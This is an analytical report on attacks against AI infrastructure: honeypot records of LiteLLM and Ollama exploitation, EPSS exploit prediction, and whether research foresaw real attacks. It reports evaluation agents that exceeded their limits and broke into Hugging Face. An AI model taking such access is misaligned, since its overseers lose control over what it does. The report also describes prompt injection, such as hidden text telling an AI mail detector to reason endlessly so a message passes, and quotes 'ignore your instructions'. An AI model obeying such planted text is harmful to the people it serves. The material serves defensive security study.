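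Microsoft calls the earlier contact a useful precursor, although it doesn't show that the same person was responsible for both events. On its own, such a contact might well have come from a researcher, as GreyNoise thought most of its own examples had. But an operator who sees a real server make this connection doesn't need to know who caused it, because the server has acted on an outsider's request and needs fixing in any case. A scan that reaches a server without succeeding deserves much less attention.

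Microsoft reports no such precursor in the other two cases. In one, intruders probably entered a LiteLLM gateway through known flaws in its exposed interface. They took model providers' keys from the program's settings, copied more from its database and installed mining software. They also searched for rival miners and removed the rivals' scheduled tasks, so they evidently expected that other criminals had already found the machine. In the other case, intruders probably used another flaw to bypass the login of Kestra, a program that runs automated workflows, then created a workflow that ran their commands.

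Matching the addresses of scanners and intruders will miss many connections, since an attacker can scan from one machine and attack from another. A better test would be to set up two groups of identical decoys, block known scanners from one group, and count the later attempts to exploit each. If the group that blocked scanners received far fewer attempts, scanning would be a step towards attack rather than just coinciding with it.

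### How soon attackers use a new flaw

For AI software, Zenity provides one properly dated interval between disclosure and attack. On 10 April 2026, researchers disclosed a LiteLLM flaw that could let an attacker run code through the gateway's customisable safety checks. Zenity's decoys recorded the first attempts to exploit it within five days. Over six weeks, they received nearly 600 such requests from eight addresses. The requests progressed from simple probes to attempts to run commands on the underlying machine. The five-day figure covers only attacks on the decoys, so other systems may have been attacked sooner.

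Monthly updates would often come too late. If a flaw becomes public on a random day of a 30-day cycle, a company has a five-in-six chance of waiting more than five days for its next update. Attackers may not reach the company in that time, but a gateway open to the internet has little protection other than updates.

Wiz says attackers often build exploits for open-source AI software as soon as a fix appears in the public code, before the flaw has a CVE identifier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities* describes two more LiteLLM flaws, which the security company Check Point published on 13 October, and reports no attacks that used them. LiteLLM had already fixed both in version 1.83.9, and the newest safe version eight days later was 1.106.2, according to Help Net Security. Customers who updated regularly were therefore protected before the announcement,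 but anyone who compared the old and new code could also have found the flaws by then.

Attackers can keep targeting old flaws more often than new ones. Zenity's decoys recorded almost 3,000 attempts to steal keys through LiteLLM's connection test, about five times as many as for the flaw disclosed in April. LiteLLM had patched the original weakness under a 2024 identifier, but attackers could get around the patch, and several later releases were still vulnerable.

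Figures for software in general suggest even less time. GreyNoise (2026) cites Mandiant's finding that the mean time from disclosure to exploitation has fallen to minus seven days, meaning that exploitation begins on average a week before disclosure. This average can mislead, because a few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can outweigh all the others. For example, if attackers exploit nine flaws five days after disclosure and a tenth 115 days before it, the mean is also minus seven days, even though defenders have five days' warning in nine of the ten cases. GreyNoise also cites the company VulnCheck's more informative finding that about 29% of the flaws listed as known to be exploited in 2025 were being exploited on or before the day they were published.

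In *The CVE Wayback Machine*, Pauley, Barford and McDaniel used two years of data on previously unknown flaws, collected by a large network of cloud-based sensors, to build statistical models of when exploitation begins. Doing the same for AI software would require the date of the first attack on each of dozens of flaws, so a single five-day interval is not enough.

### Predicting which flaws attackers will use

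Companies can't fix every flaw at once. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites research on hundreds of companies that fixed a median of only 15.5% of their open flaws each month. Companies could use a prediction of which flaws attackers will exploit to decide which to fix first.

Suppose a company's software has 200 flaws and attackers will exploit 10 of them in the coming month. A predictor flags 8 of those 10, along with 19 of the other 190. Its recall, the share of exploited flaws that it flags, is 80%, and it wrongly flags only 10% of the rest. But its precision, the share of its alerts that are right, is about 30% (8 of 27). The predictor is still useful, since fixing 27 flaws instead of 200 removes most of the danger. If attackers were going to exploit only 2 of the 200 and the predictor's error rates stayed the same, about 7% of its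 alerts would be right.

Each day, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates, for every published flaw in the CVE register, the probability that sensors will record an attempt to exploit it within the next 30 days. Its scores are free to use.

The third version, which Jacobs and colleagues describe, uses 1,477 pieces of information about each flaw, including its age, the vendor, the type of weakness, words in its description, whether exploit code is public, and how often people mention it on Twitter. The model consists of many decision trees that each sort flaws through a series of questions, and each new tree is trained to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. The model learns from past attempts to exploit flaws, recorded by the sensors of four organisations, including GreyNoise.

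To test it, Jacobs and colleagues made predictions from the information available on 1 December 2022 and compared them with the attempts recorded over the next 30 days. They tested simpler rules the same way, such as fixing the flaws with the highest CVSS scores (a standard 0-to-10 measure of severity), those CISA lists as known to be exploited, or those with an exploit in the hacking toolkit Metasploit.

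| Flaws to fix | Share of all published flaws | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPSS probability of 36% or more | 3.5% | 78.5% | 67.8% |
| CVSS score of 9.7 or more | 13.7% | 6.5% | 32.3% |
| On CISA's list | 0.5% | 53.2% | 5.9% |
| In Metasploit | about 1% | 60.5% | 14.9% |

EPSS is clearly a better guide than severity to what attackers will try. Jacobs and colleagues appear to have picked the thresholds, 36% for EPSS and 9.7 for severity, because they gave the best balance of precision and recall on the test data. A company that had to choose a threshold in advance would probably do a little worse.

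Jacobs and colleagues also tested the probabilities themselves with the Brier score:

B = (1/N) × [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (p_N − o_N)²]

Here N is the number of flaws, p is the predicted probability for each flaw, and o is 1 if sensors recorded an attempt and 0 otherwise. A perfect score is 0, and EPSS scored 0.0162. This score is low partly because sensors recorded attempts against only about 4% of flaws that month. Predicting 4% for every flaw would have scored about 0.04.

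Later versions of EPSS did well in tests by Empirical Security, which now trains the model and sells support for it. According to the company's *Introducing EPSS v4*, fixing every flaw with a severity of 7 or more catches about three-quarters of the exploited flaws, but it means fixing half of all flaws, and only about 6% of those fixed are exploited. The fourth version of EPSS catches about the same share by selecting 6% of all flaws, and 47% of those selected are exploited. The company's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the fifth version, released in June 2026, scored 0.633 on a measure of ranking, against 0.514 for the fourth on the same data. Random guesses would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1. Outsiders can compare the published scores with later attacks, but *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that the underlying data, model and code are not public.

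EPSS counts any recorded attempt as exploitation, even if it fails or the target doesn't have the flaw. The sensors also can't distinguish researchers from criminals. A high probability is therefore partly a prediction that people will scan for the flaw. *FORGE* (2026) adds that EPSS doesn't check whether public exploit code works. The paper also cites a study by Parla in which scores were often low or missing when serious flaws entered CISA's list. In such cases, EPSS would have given little warning before the first confirmed attacks.

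### Would the predictions work for AI software?

Neither Jacobs and colleagues nor Empirical Security reports results for AI software separately, so these tests don't show how precise EPSS is for LiteLLM or Ollama. There are reasons to expect EPSS to do worse on them. The third version has no separate input for vendors with fewer than ten recorded flaws, which probably leaves out many young AI projects. Its sensors detect an attack only after someone has written a rule for it. However, flaws in a well-known gateway attract public exploit code and discussion, both of which raise a score.

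Researchers could easily set up a basic test by taking each AI flaw's EPSS score on the day of its publication and checking whether AI honeypots recorded an attempt to exploit it in the next 30 days. They would need enough flaws to get a meaningful result. If sensors recorded attempts against only five flaws, correctly predicting four instead of three would raise recall from 60% to 80%.

Even an accurate EPSS score might be too slow. It gives the probability of an attack within 30 days, a window chosen to suit monthly updates, so an operator can't tell from a score of 50% whether the attack would come tomorrow or in four weeks. For a widely used gateway, installing the fix at once is probably better than waiting for the score to rise.

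Many routes into an AI service also have no entry in the register. A model server left open by its owner has no software flaw to score, and many of the scanners were looking for such servers. Similarly, LiteLLM's October package compromise began with a leaked key. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* reports that the team noticed the leak and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked this one. The attacker used it on 10 October, eleven days before the malicious release, so login records for the system it opened were a more promising source of warning than any ranking of flaws.

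### Surges of scanning before a disclosure

GreyNoise has also studied whether scanning can provide warning of unpublished flaws. It might, because attackers who know of such a flaw may scan for machines that have it, and people who try old exploits on a product may discover new ones. GreyNoise examined 216 spikes of hostile activity since September 2024. In 80% of cases, a new flaw in the same technology became public within six weeks, and in 50% within three.

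GreyNoise (2025) studied equipment at the edge of company networks, such as firewalls and remote-access systems, and reports that the pattern appeared only in products from eight vendors, none of them AI products. The 80% figure also needs a comparison with ordinary weeks. A product with an average of one new flaw a month, disclosed at random times, would have at least one in about 75% of six-week periods. Vendors with frequent disclosures could therefore come close to 80% by chance.

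A follow-up in April 2026 made this comparison using 147.8 million sessions aimed at the products of 18 network-equipment vendors between 14 December 2025 and 27 March 2026. About half of the 104 surges came within three weeks before a disclosure by the same vendor, 36% more than expected by chance, according to SC Media's *GreyNoise finds attacker activity surges before vulnerability disclosures*. If that means 36% more surges, chance would account for about 39 of the 53 or so that were followed by a disclosure. The remaining 14 are some evidence that surges help predict disclosures, but they are only about one in seven of all the surges.

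In CyberScoop's *Network ‘background noise’ may predict the next big edge-device vulnerability*, GreyNoise's founder Andrew Morris says the pattern is "like clockwork". The company's own report more cautiously presents its warning signs as hypotheses to investigate, not tested detection rules. The numbers better support the cautious view. The median warning of 11 days would be valuable if it were reliable, but an operator who prepared for an emergency after every surge would be wrong about half the time, and would often be right only because the vendor publishes so many flaws.

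GreyNoise didn't include AI vendors in the follow-up either. Its method could be applied to model servers once honeypots have recorded enough surges and disclosures to compare, but counting sessions won't be enough. GreyNoise has most confidence in a warning when sessions and the number of addresses rise together, and the New Year campaign, the largest surge its Ollama decoys recorded, came from two addresses.

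## Did research foresee the attacks that came?

Scanning gives at most a few weeks' warning of a new flaw. Academic researchers can sometimes warn years ahead, because they can show that an attack works before anyone has a reason to use it. Tramèr and colleagues did this for model extraction in 2016.

One successful prediction is too little evidence that researchers are good at foreseeing attacks. Judging that also requires counting the attacks they missed and the warnings that were not followed by attacks.

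### Lead times

A lead time would lengthen if somebody found an older demonstration and shorten if they found an earlier real attack. The second correction is more likely because criminals, unlike researchers, try to hide their attacks. The lead times below are therefore closer to upper limits than to best estimates.

| Attack | First public demonstration | First documented real use | Lead time | Resemblance to the prediction |
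|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction by queries | 2016 | By late 2024 (uncertain) | About 8 years | Same method, far more queries |
| Indirect prompt injection | 2023 | By November 2025 (uncertain) | Under 3 years | Same method, mostly crude, no confirmed loss |
| Training-data poisoning | By 2012 | 2016 or by 2022, depending on what counts (uncertain) | 4 to 10 years | Slight |
| Malicious model files | Undated, older than model sharing | By 2026 (uncertain) | Can't be calculated | Close |
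| Evasion by simple tricks | 2004 | Before the research | None | Research described existing practice |
| Evasion using gradients | 2013 | None confirmed | More than 12 years so far | – |
| Theft of model access | None known | By May 2024 | None | – |

The dates when researchers demonstrated these attacks are fairly well established. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) credits Greshake and colleagues with indirect prompt injection in 2023, a year after Perez and Ribeiro described the direct kind. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites a 2012 paper on poisoning support vector machines, an older type of classifier. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) traces research on evasion to 2004, when spammers were already disguising words to get past filters.

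The dates of first real use are less certain. US agencies say the extraction campaigns go back at least to late 2024. Google's survey counted malicious injections on web pages in November 2025, but the first ones probably appeared earlier. Many people would date the first poisoning attack to March 2016, when users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages, although they did it simply by chatting with it. The weakness behind malicious model files is older than model sharing, so the date of the first warning depends on whether a general warning to Python programmers counts. It is also unclear which malicious model came first.

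### How far the real attacks matched

Extraction came closest to what research had predicted, but its scale surprised even researchers who wanted more realistic threat models. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compared the assumptions behind published attacks with answers from 271 people who build AI systems. In 25 of 40 papers on extraction, the attacks needed between 100 and 100,000 queries, but only 12% of the practitioners allowed outsiders a number in that range. Just over half allowed fewer than 100 or none, and about 16% set no limit.

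The smallest copying campaign for which Google or Anthropic has given a figure involved 100,000 prompts, and Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone. Grosse and colleagues concluded that researchers assumed attackers had more access than they have in practice. That conclusion may have been correct for their survey sample, which left out people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT. Copiers targeted those products because their owners sell queries by the million.

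Real poisoning attacks resembled the research much less. Researchers had mostly imagined an attacker who slips altered examples into a training set, and the attacker changed 10% to 30% of the data in 13 of the 16 poisoning papers in the same comparison. The best-described real case comes from an earlier survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022). One respondent wrote that a partner company's employees, who labelled training data and felt threatened by automation, had stalled or sabotaged the work. They needed no algorithm, and access controls wouldn't have stopped them, because labelling the data was their job.

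Researchers also predicted the wrong target for attacks through corrupted software. Before the attacks on LiteLLM, they had shown that an altered code library could make a finished model misbehave by changing the order of its training data or its starting weights. The attackers who corrupted LiteLLM stole the keys instead of tampering with the models.

Attackers used prompt injection through the mechanism that research predicted, but for more varied purposes. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) describes a test in which 31 of 36 real applications were susceptible. Most of the injections found on web pages since then have been pranks or attempts to spoil scrapers' data. TechInformed describes a more hostile injection that Proofpoint found in a message. Hidden instructions told an AI-based detector to reason repeatedly before reaching a verdict, which could use up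 the detector's resources and let the message through.

Nobody seems to have published a demonstration of LLMjacking before criminals started doing it. There was little to demonstrate, because a stolen key works for whoever holds it. Practitioners' everyday security problems were a better guide to this attack than the research was. When Grosse and colleagues asked about attacks on AI in the 2022 survey, one respondent replied that crypto-miners had hit the organisation "pretty hard". Cryptojacking, like LLMjacking, runs up the victim's computing bill. What criminals sell has changed since then, and Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) documents them selling brokered keys for Claude, ChatGPT and Grok.

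### Do real attackers compute gradients?

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that this mismatch is general. According to the paper, attackers beat machine-learning systems with simple tactics, so practitioners give low priority to the defences that academics propose. Many of the paper's positions came out of a research seminar in July 2022, where people from industry repeatedly said that real attackers guess.

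The gradient in the title is the main tool of academic evasion attacks. Suppose that a detector gives a web page a score, s, for how much it looks like phishing. In the simplest version of the attack, the attacker replaces the page's features, x, with

x′ = x − ε × sign(∂s/∂x)

Here ∂s/∂x is the gradient, which shows whether a small increase in each feature would raise or lower the score. The attacker changes every feature by an amount ε in the direction that lowers the score, and repeats until the detector accepts the page. To calculate the gradient, the attacker needs the model's weights or a substitute model that behaves similarly.

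Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database for attacks of this kind and found none. They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022, the detector had passed about 9,000 samples to human experts because it could not classify them with confidence. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. A closer look at a few of the others revealed tricks that phishers had used for decades.

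The second case is Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The first layers block attacks that depend on volume, including repeated queries, and few messages reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. Spammers also see the result only after a delay, so they may not learn which change made the difference. An attack that works on an isolated model would have to get past the earlier layers and cope with this delay.

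In the third case, a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector using as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on what they knew about phishing rather than on an algorithm. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that counting queries is a poor measure of the effort behind an attack, because an attack with few queries may take a lot of someone's time. Konstantin Berlin, the head of Sophos AI, similarly said that for crime as a business, the expensive part is building a tool that produces varied attacks without a recognisable mark, not the optimisation.

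Academic researchers seldom consider such costs. Apruzzese and colleagues counted 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, among 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Three of the 88 gave a cost in dollars, and none measured human effort.

The phishing evidence can't rule out more thorough attackers, because the team examined only pages that had left the detector uncertain. A really successful attack would have made the detector confident that the page was harmless, so the experts would never have seen it. The finding still has some value, since an attacker who made the smallest change that worked might well have ended up in the sample. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that attackers may compute gradients, but write that they themselves "cannot prove it (yet)".

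Another reply is that attackers never needed gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could make random changes to a file, keep whichever works best and repeat. Apart from the guessing, this is the same strategy as in the academic attack, and a defence against one might help against the other. In the paper's experiments, the gradient was good at identifying the changes that mattered, so an attacker who guessed instead would probably need more attempts.

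The original claim looks strongest for systems that attackers can't query. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies it to network intrusion detectors, where outsiders can't see the model or query it. Attackers there do better with changes that require no knowledge of the model. In Grosse and colleagues' larger survey, only 4.1% of practitioners gave outsiders the access needed for an attack with full knowledge of the model, while 34.6% gave enough for a query-based attack.

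Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues repeated the claim in *Beyond Predictable Paths* (September 2026), writing that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, credential theft and supply-chain compromise to sophisticated attacks on a model. They cite the earlier work instead of reporting a new search, as the paper on network intrusions does, so the agreement between the papers is weaker evidence than it looks. They also think the sophisticated attacks deserve attention despite their rarity, because autonomous agents could make the consequences much worse.

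The argument about cost has held up better than the argument about gradients. It correctly implies that criminals who want free use of a model will steal an API key before they try a more sophisticated attack. It also fits model extraction, which takes many queries but costs much less than developing a frontier model from scratch.

### What practitioners say they have met

Surveys can reach attacks that companies never publish. In 2020 Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed 28 organisations and found most of them unprepared for attacks on their models. Poisoning worried them most. Two years later, Grosse and colleagues asked 139 practitioners what had actually happened to them. 24 people (17.3%) said that someone or something had circumvented their AI systems, and most of them described it:

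- Five described something specific to machine learning, three of them evasion and two poisoning.
- Six described data breaches.
- Four described ordinary attacks, such as botnets.
- Nine gave no detail, or too little to classify.

Even the five reported cases may not all have been deliberate attacks. Two of the three evasion cases involved self-driving cars that misread images, and the respondents themselves doubted that anyone had caused this on purpose. In the third, job applicants tailored their applications to the software. The 139 respondents therefore reported perhaps three deliberate attacks on machine learning, one of them described only vaguely.

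More recent surveys give much higher figures. Gartner (2025) surveyed 302 security leaders between March and May 2025. Lakera, which published the *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* (2025), sells protection for AI applications, and Kroll is a risk consultancy.

| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues, 2022 | A circumvention specific to machine learning | 3.6% |
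| Lakera | An incident related to generative AI in the past year | 15% |
| Gartner | An attack on generative AI infrastructure in the past year | 29% |
| Gartner | An attack on an AI application through its prompt | 32% |
| Kroll | An incident involving AI applications or models in two years | 76% |

Companies used AI far more in 2025 than in 2022, so some of the difference is probably real. But the surveys also asked different questions. Lakera's incidents include biased outputs, which can occur without an attacker. Kroll's wording could cover an employee who pasted a confidential file into a chatbot. Gartner's 32% is closest to a count of attacks, but a shop may have answered yes just because a customer typed "ignore your instructions" into its chatbot, even if the attempt failed. So the figure is compatible with there being no confirmed losses from injection.

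Respondents may also not know the answer. Business Journal Daily's *AI Security Company Releases 2026 Threat Report* describes a vendor's survey in which 31% of respondents couldn't say whether their organisation had suffered an AI breach in the past year, and 53% admitted withholding news of one. Respondents most often cited malware in public repositories of models and code as the source of AI breaches (35%).

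As a check, Grosse and colleagues asked in a 2022 survey how relevant a made-up attack was, in which training data deletes a model that nobody has trained yet. Respondents rated it well below the real attacks, but some still expressed great concern. Surveys that find widespread worry about AI attacks would be more convincing if they included a question like this.

Collections of incidents suggest that ordinary failures matter most. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) collected 32 AI security incidents and traced many of them to neglect of established security and privacy practices.

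### Scoring the forecasts

Gartner made the best-known numerical forecast about attacks on AI. As other writers usually quote it, the company predicted that 30% of AI cyberattacks through 2022 would use poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial samples (evasion). The forecast has a number and a deadline, so it looks easy to check.

Gartner's forecast is hard to check because it is unclear which attacks belong in the total. If "AI cyberattacks" means attacks on AI systems, the 2022 survey is about the nearest thing to a test. Of the 24 people who reported a circumvention, five (21%) described poisoning or evasion. Without the nine whose answers were too vague to use, the share is five of 15, or 33%. Gartner's figure was therefore too high or slightly too low, depending on whether those nine are included, and the survey counted people rather than attacks. If the phrase also includes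 attacks that use AI, the total would be different.

Google's forecast of November 2025 is even harder to score. SiliconANGLE's *Google Cloud report warns of AI-driven cyberattacks and global extortion surge* (2025) reports that Google expected prompt injection to grow in 2026 as companies built language models into everyday work, and said it could lead to large-scale data breaches. The direction seems to have been right, since Google's count of malicious injections rose by 32% between that month and February. But Google set no threshold, so a 1% increase would also have fulfilled the forecast. Nobody has documented such a large breach, but this doesn't disprove the forecast, because Google said only that one was possible.

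The same forecast included a more specific warning about "shadow agents" that employees install without permission and that expose company data. Less than three months later, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. That is fairly close to the warning, although it isn't clear how many panels belonged to employees rather than private users. The warning would have helped a security team that read it and checked which agents its staff had installed.

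In February 2026 Google also predicted that other businesses with AI models would probably face extraction attacks in the near future. OpenAI and Anthropic already had. The prediction remains open for smaller companies, and will stay open because Google gave no date by which it should come true.

None of these forecasts was precise enough to be clearly judged right or wrong, and only Gartner's came close. A checkable forecast might give a 40% probability that at least one company will publicly confirm losing more than $100,000 to an indirect prompt injection by the end of 2027. Its squared error, which the Brier score uses, would be 0.16 if no company did and 0.36 if one did. Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25 either way. A single result would prove little, but a security company that published 50 such forecasts a year would soon have a record that customers could judge.

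### Missing attackers and an unexpected one

By February 2026, Google had seen no state-backed intruders directly attack a frontier model, although many people would have expected them to be the first attackers. Warnings about such attacks therefore remain unfulfilled on the public record. They should count as unresolved rather than false, because, as *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* notes, sophisticated attackers' successes may never become public.

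In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face. Pustozerova and colleagues mention this incident and a similar one involving Anthropic as cases in which agents exceeded their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to outside systems.

The usual threat models have no obvious place for another company's test agent. Grosse and colleagues describe attackers by their knowledge, capabilities and goals, and distinguish a company's employees and clients from third parties. Foundjem and colleagues divide threats into trusted insiders and outsiders. A test agent from another company is technically an outsider, but neither scheme would have led Hugging Face to prepare for one. Part of the reason is that the work is divided between security, which Pustozerova and colleagues describe as protecting an AI system from malicious outsiders, and safety, which they describe as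 protecting outsiders from the system. People who work on AI safety had long worried about agents that exceed their limits, but they treated this as a danger of developing AI, and other companies didn't list such agents as likely intruders.

The omission matters less for some defences than for others. Patching software and revoking keys help against agents as well as people, because both need a software flaw or a working credential to get in. Threat intelligence from criminal markets doesn't help against an agent under evaluation, which has nothing to sell and no accomplices to recruit. The developer running the evaluation is much better placed to give a warning.

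### Counting the false alarms

The table of lead times overstates how well researchers predict attacks, because most of its rows are attacks that happened. Suppose researchers demonstrate 50 attacks and criminals eventually use five of them. A table of those five would show perfect recall, since researchers demonstrated every one before criminals used it. It would leave out precision, which is only 10% because criminals never used the other 45.

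A fairer test starts with a list that nobody chose for its outcome. In 2023 Grosse and colleagues named the six attacks that AI security researchers had studied most:

- **Model stealing**, or extraction, has since become common.
- **Evasion** is common in its simple forms and unconfirmed in its mathematical ones.
- **Poisoning** has a few real cases, most of them doubtful.
- **Backdoors**, which make a model misbehave when it meets a planted trigger, have little or no record of malicious use.
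- **Membership inference**, which reveals whether a particular record was in the training data, has no clear case either.
- **Attribute inference**, which reveals other properties of the training data, is also missing from the record.

Of the six kinds of attack on the list, research clearly foresaw one and partly foresaw two, and the other three have no known case. The list also omits three of the four kinds of attack with the best evidence since 2024: stolen access, compromised packages and prompt injection. Researchers had already described prompt injection by 2023, but it wasn't yet among the most studied attacks. Six items are too few for a reliable success rate, and membership inference attacks may have happened without the victims noticing. Even so, what researchers studied most in 2023 was a poor guide to the attacks operators would face three years later.

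A larger count would need a rule for deciding which attacks are real. Foundjem and colleagues collected 93 threats, 55 of them from the research literature, and describe the 26 from ATLAS as real-world incidents. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews ATLAS's case studies and other supposedly real cases, and separates out those in which academics attacked a system without malice, sometimes one in production. If such cases count as real, researchers can make their own warnings come true by carrying out the attacks. A sensible rule would require a malicious attacker, a target in ordinary use, and use of the distinctive step that the researchers had described.

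Judging whether research foresaw attacks requires checking each warning against later incidents, not just comparing totals. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) analyses 320 AI incidents and 359 research papers, but the incidents include discrimination and misinformation, and several papers may describe the same attack. The number of papers also depends on what academics find practical to study. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that universities are better placed to show that a system is vulnerable than to build and maintain a defence, which skews the literature towards attacks. As researchers publish more attacks, more of them will match later incidents by chance.

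The count also needs a fixed period, because some warnings have not had time to come true. Suppose ten warnings were published five years ago, and one comes true each year for ten years. Five have come true so far, with an average lead time of three years, but the average for all ten will be 5.5 years. It would also be wrong to count the other five as false alarms, since they will come true later. A better measure is the share of warnings that came true within five years of publication, leaving out warnings less than five years old.

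Some warnings will look wrong because defenders acted on them and prevented the attack. These warnings can't be distinguished from false alarms without evidence of what the defenders changed, so a count of false alarms will be somewhat too high.

The 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues collected would be a good starting point for testing whether research foresaw later attacks. They date from 2019 to 2021, so nearly all are now at least five years old, and they weren't selected based on whether anyone later used the attacks. Two people working separately could group the attack papers by technique, search for a malicious use of each technique, and publish the ones for which they found none.

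## Sharing warnings, and whether they prevent attacks

Even a correct warning may not prevent an attack. The attack on Trivy exposed publishing keys at LiteLLM, and the keys still worked when criminals used them more than four days later. A warning helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it before the attacker has finished, and whoever sees an attack first often can't stop it alone. For example, a model provider may notice that thieves are using a hospital's key, but only the hospital can find out how they got in.

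### What defenders can pass on

| Item | What the recipient can do with it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Block it, or search old logs for it | Attackers soon move on, and innocent customers may share the address |
| Stolen key | Revoke it | Only the issuer or owner can do this |
| Hash of a package or model file | Refuse to install or load the file | Any change to the file gives it a new hash |
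| Account pattern, such as a shared payment card | Look for linked accounts | It may expose innocent customers' data |
| Injection text | Test or train a filter | Attackers can paraphrase it |
| Technique | Write a detection rule or change the system | It takes skilled work |

Anyone who finds a stolen key should send it only to the issuer or the owner, because circulating it would let more people misuse it. Two providers can check whether they have found the same key by comparing hashes. Exact matching works well here because changing even one character makes a key useless.

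IP addresses are easier to circulate, but they go out of date. Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce four addresses that the security company NSFOCUS connected with malicious models on Hugging Face. NSFOCUS last recorded an attack from one in 2019 and from another in October 2022. It gave no attack dates for the other two, which belong to research networks in Sri Lanka and South Korea. Blocking all four today might cut off some academics without stopping any attacker.

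Public collections of injection text vary greatly in quality, according to an assessment by the AI security company HiddenLayer that Krawczyk and colleagues report. HiddenLayer advises against using one of the largest, which has 602,000 samples, because they are unlabelled and cover a narrow range of attacks. It recommends a collection of only 5,000 samples, 60% of them harmless. A filter needs harmless examples to learn what to let through, but if some of the samples marked harmless are really attacks, it will learn to let attacks through too. HiddenLayer suspected this fault in another collection.

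### Recognising an altered copy

Krawczyk and colleagues list malicious model files by their SHA-1 hashes, which are 40-character fingerprints. The SHA-1 hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins 2fd4e1c6. Changing "dog" to "cog" gives a hash that begins de9f2c7f, and the two hashes give no sign that the sentences are nearly the same. An attacker can likewise give a malicious model a new hash by slightly changing one weight out of 100 million, without noticeably affecting the model's behavior.

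Similarity hashing can still match the altered file to the original. Suppose the fingerprint of a known malicious file is 10110010. An altered copy has the fingerprint 10110011, which differs in one position, and an unrelated file has 01101001, which differs in six. The number of differing positions is called the Hamming distance. A scanner that flags every file within a distance of two would catch the altered copy and ignore the unrelated file. Real fingerprints are much longer, which allows finer distinctions.

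Krawczyk and colleagues discuss several ways to make such fingerprints. TLSH and LZJD, two methods from malware analysis, summarise a file's contents without using information about what the file is for. Deep hashing extracts features such as a model's weights, architecture or the way it splits text into tokens, then turns them into a binary code. A search could start with exact hashes, which are fast, then combine the scores of several similarity methods for files with no exact match. Krawczyk and colleagues did not test any of these methods on malicious models, so the error rates are unknown.

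The choice of threshold matters a lot when nearly all files are harmless. In this invented example, a sharing site holds a million model files, 200 of which are altered copies of known malicious ones, and a reviewer needs ten minutes to check each flagged file.

| Rule | Altered copies caught | Harmless files flagged | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strict similarity threshold | 120 | 50 | 28 |
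| Loose similarity threshold | 190 | 5,000 | 865 |

The loose threshold catches 70 more malicious files than the strict one, but each additional file takes about 12 hours of review. A large site might consider that worthwhile. It could also hold back close matches and only show users a warning about looser ones.

Defenders also have to decide which part of the file to compare. A malicious model file may be a popular harmless model with a command added to its loading steps. If a scanner compares the weights, it will flag the harmless original and thousands of legitimate variants of it. Comparing only the loading steps avoids these false alarms, but it doesn't help when the attacker has altered the weights themselves. Comparing weights is unreliable in that case too, because the closest match to a subtly poisoned model is usually the harmless model it came from.

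### The developers' private channel

In March 2025, all member companies of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and capability advances specific to frontier AI, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The companies in the pilot are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may share jailbreaks and other weaknesses, details of people who try to gain access to models or manipulate them, and findings about dangerous capabilities.

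The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, explains that recipients may use shared information only for listed purposes, such as building profiles of attackers or generating synthetic training data to fix a known safety gap. A company that learned of a weakness in a rival's model could therefore fix the same weakness in its own, but presumably couldn't use the report to improve its model's programming ability.

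Few results have been published. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, safety protocols and information about security flaws. The May brief adds that this led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies. Neither document gives the number of warnings, the number that recipients acted on, or an example of an attack that a warning stopped. Confidentiality may explain the missing examples, but publishing the counts would reveal very little to attackers.

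The pilot also leaves out most victims. Businesses that have had their model keys stolen and resold aren't members, and neither are projects such as LiteLLM. The Forum intends to extend the scheme to non-members, starting with other frontier developers. That would help against copiers who move from one provider to the next, but it wouldn't reach the operator of an exposed gateway.

### MITRE and the US government

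MITRE's incident-sharing scheme is open to a wider range of organisations. Anyone can submit an incident through a public site, and MITRE then considers the submitter's organisation for membership of a trusted group that receives anonymised reports. MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) says a report can describe the AI components affected, the system and its users, the attacker, and how the attack was detected. Reports build on STIX 2.1, a standard format that many security tools can already read.

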